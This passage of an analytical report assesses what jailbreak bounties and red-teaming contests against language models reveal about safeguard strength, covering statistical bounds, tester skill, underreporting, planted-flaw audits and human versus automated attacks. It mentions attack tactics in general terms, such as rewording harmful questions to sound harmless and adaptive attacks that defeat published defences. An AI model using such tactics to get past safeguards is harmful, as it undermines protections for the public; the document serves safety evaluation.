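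For 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak, the bound is 3/1,700, or one success per 567 hours. The true rate could be much lower, or zero. But the result doesn't rule out that 14 people working full-time would find a universal jailbreak in about a week, on average. For the first bounty, the bound is one success per 1,573 hours using Anthropic's best estimate of 4,720 hours, and one per 1,081 using the low end of its range.

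The same rule applies to attempts. In the contest at the end of 2025, testers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, each of the 24 unbroken scenarios had about 324 failed attempts. The upper bound on the success rate in such a scenario is then 3/324, or 0.9% per attempt. This is higher than the 0.5% success rate of all attempts on the model, so an unbroken scenario might be no safer than a typical one.

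### Why one hour of testing isn't like another

The rule of three depends on the hours being similar and independent, and in practice they are neither. Testers' skill varies widely. In the ten-day contest that HackerOne ran with Hack The Box, about 98% of the 217 active players completed the first task, but only about 34% completed the last (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025, *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*). In the contest at the end of 2025, Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios, and four of those groups each came entirely from one person.

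If only 100 of the 1,700 hours came from people with a realistic chance of success, the upper bound on their success rate is one per 33 hours. A team of such people could break the system within a few days without contradicting the bounty's result. A group that succeeds once per 567 hours would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding within six hours, as the institute did on GPT-5.5. Experts would be much more likely to succeed that quickly, even if the safeguards were equally strong.

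How testers divide the time also matters. High-risk flaws in the two-stage version took an average of 33 hours to find, and the one universal jailbreak of the single classifier took 100 hours. If 170 people shared 1,700 hours equally, each would stop after ten hours, perhaps before anyone understood the system well enough to break it. Having 17 people work 100 hours each would test the system harder, although the rule of three gives the same bound in both cases.

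Counting attempts instead of hours doesn't solve this, because a thousand small variations on one bad idea may teach the developer less than ten different ideas. Testers made more than 100 attempts an hour on the production classifiers, which suggests that some of them used scripts.

Testers also learn from one another. In the agent contest, successes against some models rose more steeply for a time, possibly because someone found an effective technique and others reused it. Shared ideas can also lead testers to repeat the same failed attacks. If 100 testers have read about the same famous jailbreaks and try those first, their first hours will reveal little more than one tester's would.

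Testers put in the least effort where the prize is small or doesn't exist. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few subjects. An unclaimed prize for biological jailbreaks is therefore no evidence about the model's other safeguards. Even when a subject has a prize, testers may stop early. In its first bounty, Anthropic paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, and it acknowledges that testers with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

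Some successes also go unreported, because testers hold them back, sell them or publish them elsewhere. If testers report only half of their successes, 1,700 hours without a report are only as informative as 850 hours with full reporting, and the bound rises to one success per 283 hours. In the agent contest at the end of 2025, testers asked for a judgement on only about a quarter of their attempts, so the total would leave out any success they didn't recognise. A developer that provides the accounts for its bounty can reduce this problem by searching the records for harmful answers that nobody reported.

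Other conditions make an unclaimed prize stronger evidence that safeguards are effective. Testers in Anthropic's first bounty knew how the safeguards worked and usually got feedback and a second try, advantages most criminals would lack. But these advantages can't make up for a shortage of skilled testers, because knowledge and feedback don't turn a beginner into an expert.

A developer could measure how thorough its testers are by planting weaknesses. It might secretly weaken a classifier in ten places, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous subjects, and count how many the testers reported. If they found nine, it would be fairly reassuring that they reported no other flaws, but finding only two would mean they were missing most flaws, at least if the planted ones were about as hard to find as real ones.

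### What outsiders add to staff and automated attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison between people and attack software. Its contest had more than 500 participants. People and an automated search attacked 29 of the same combinations of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All human participants together | 100% |
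| Best individual who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |

Two other people tried all 29 scenarios, and both did worse than the software. The group therefore succeeded largely because its members differed. People who were weaker overall could still break a scenario that the best individual had failed to break. A developer that hired only the top performer would have missed about a quarter of the successes.

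The comparison isn't entirely fair to the search software. Many people usually attacked each scenario, while the software had a single run of up to 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have significantly improved its results. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The software used a language model to write its attacks, so newer models may since have narrowed the gap.

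The evidence on company staff is more indirect. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their designers' own tests. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers had mainly used fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose software, so they may have lacked the right tools rather than the will to find problems. Either way, people with no stake in a defence were much better at showing that it didn't work. Several of these attackers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so a company's staff can provide some of the same independence when they attack other people's work.

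Outsiders also help by looking where the developer hadn't planned to. The error that released 128 extra tokens in Anthropic's first bounty was outside the classifier, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed it. Anthropic later listed the reliability of the surrounding software as a separate security requirement.

Their persistence matters too. In the contest at the end of 2025, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that testers were running out of ideas. In Anthropic's public challenge, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so ending the test then would have given the false impression that nobody could.

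Nasr and colleagues describe large-scale human testing as expensive, whereas software can repeat the same attacks on every new version of a model. A contest also takes weeks to run, and the developer may have replaced the system by the time the organisers publish the results.

People also test some questions more than others. In Anthropic's first bounty, more than 30 reports contained an adequate answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest. Volunteers tend to choose the questions where they expect to succeed, whereas software can try every question the same number of times.

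Testers also aim at whatever the rules pay for. The first bounty paid for high scores, and some testers found an easier way to get them than defeating the safeguards. The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, by rewording the questions until they sounded harmless or by producing very long answers that gained points through volume. Anthropic believes many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

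None of these studies gave company staff, bounty testers, a specialist institute and attack software the same system, questions and number of hours. A developer could arrange such a test, but testing one system would probably not be enough. Suppose specialists found two universal jailbreaks and bounty testers found none in the same number of hours. Even if the groups were equally good, one of them would find both jailbreaks half the time. The developer would have to repeat the comparison on several systems, or count smaller flaws too, before it could say which group was better value.
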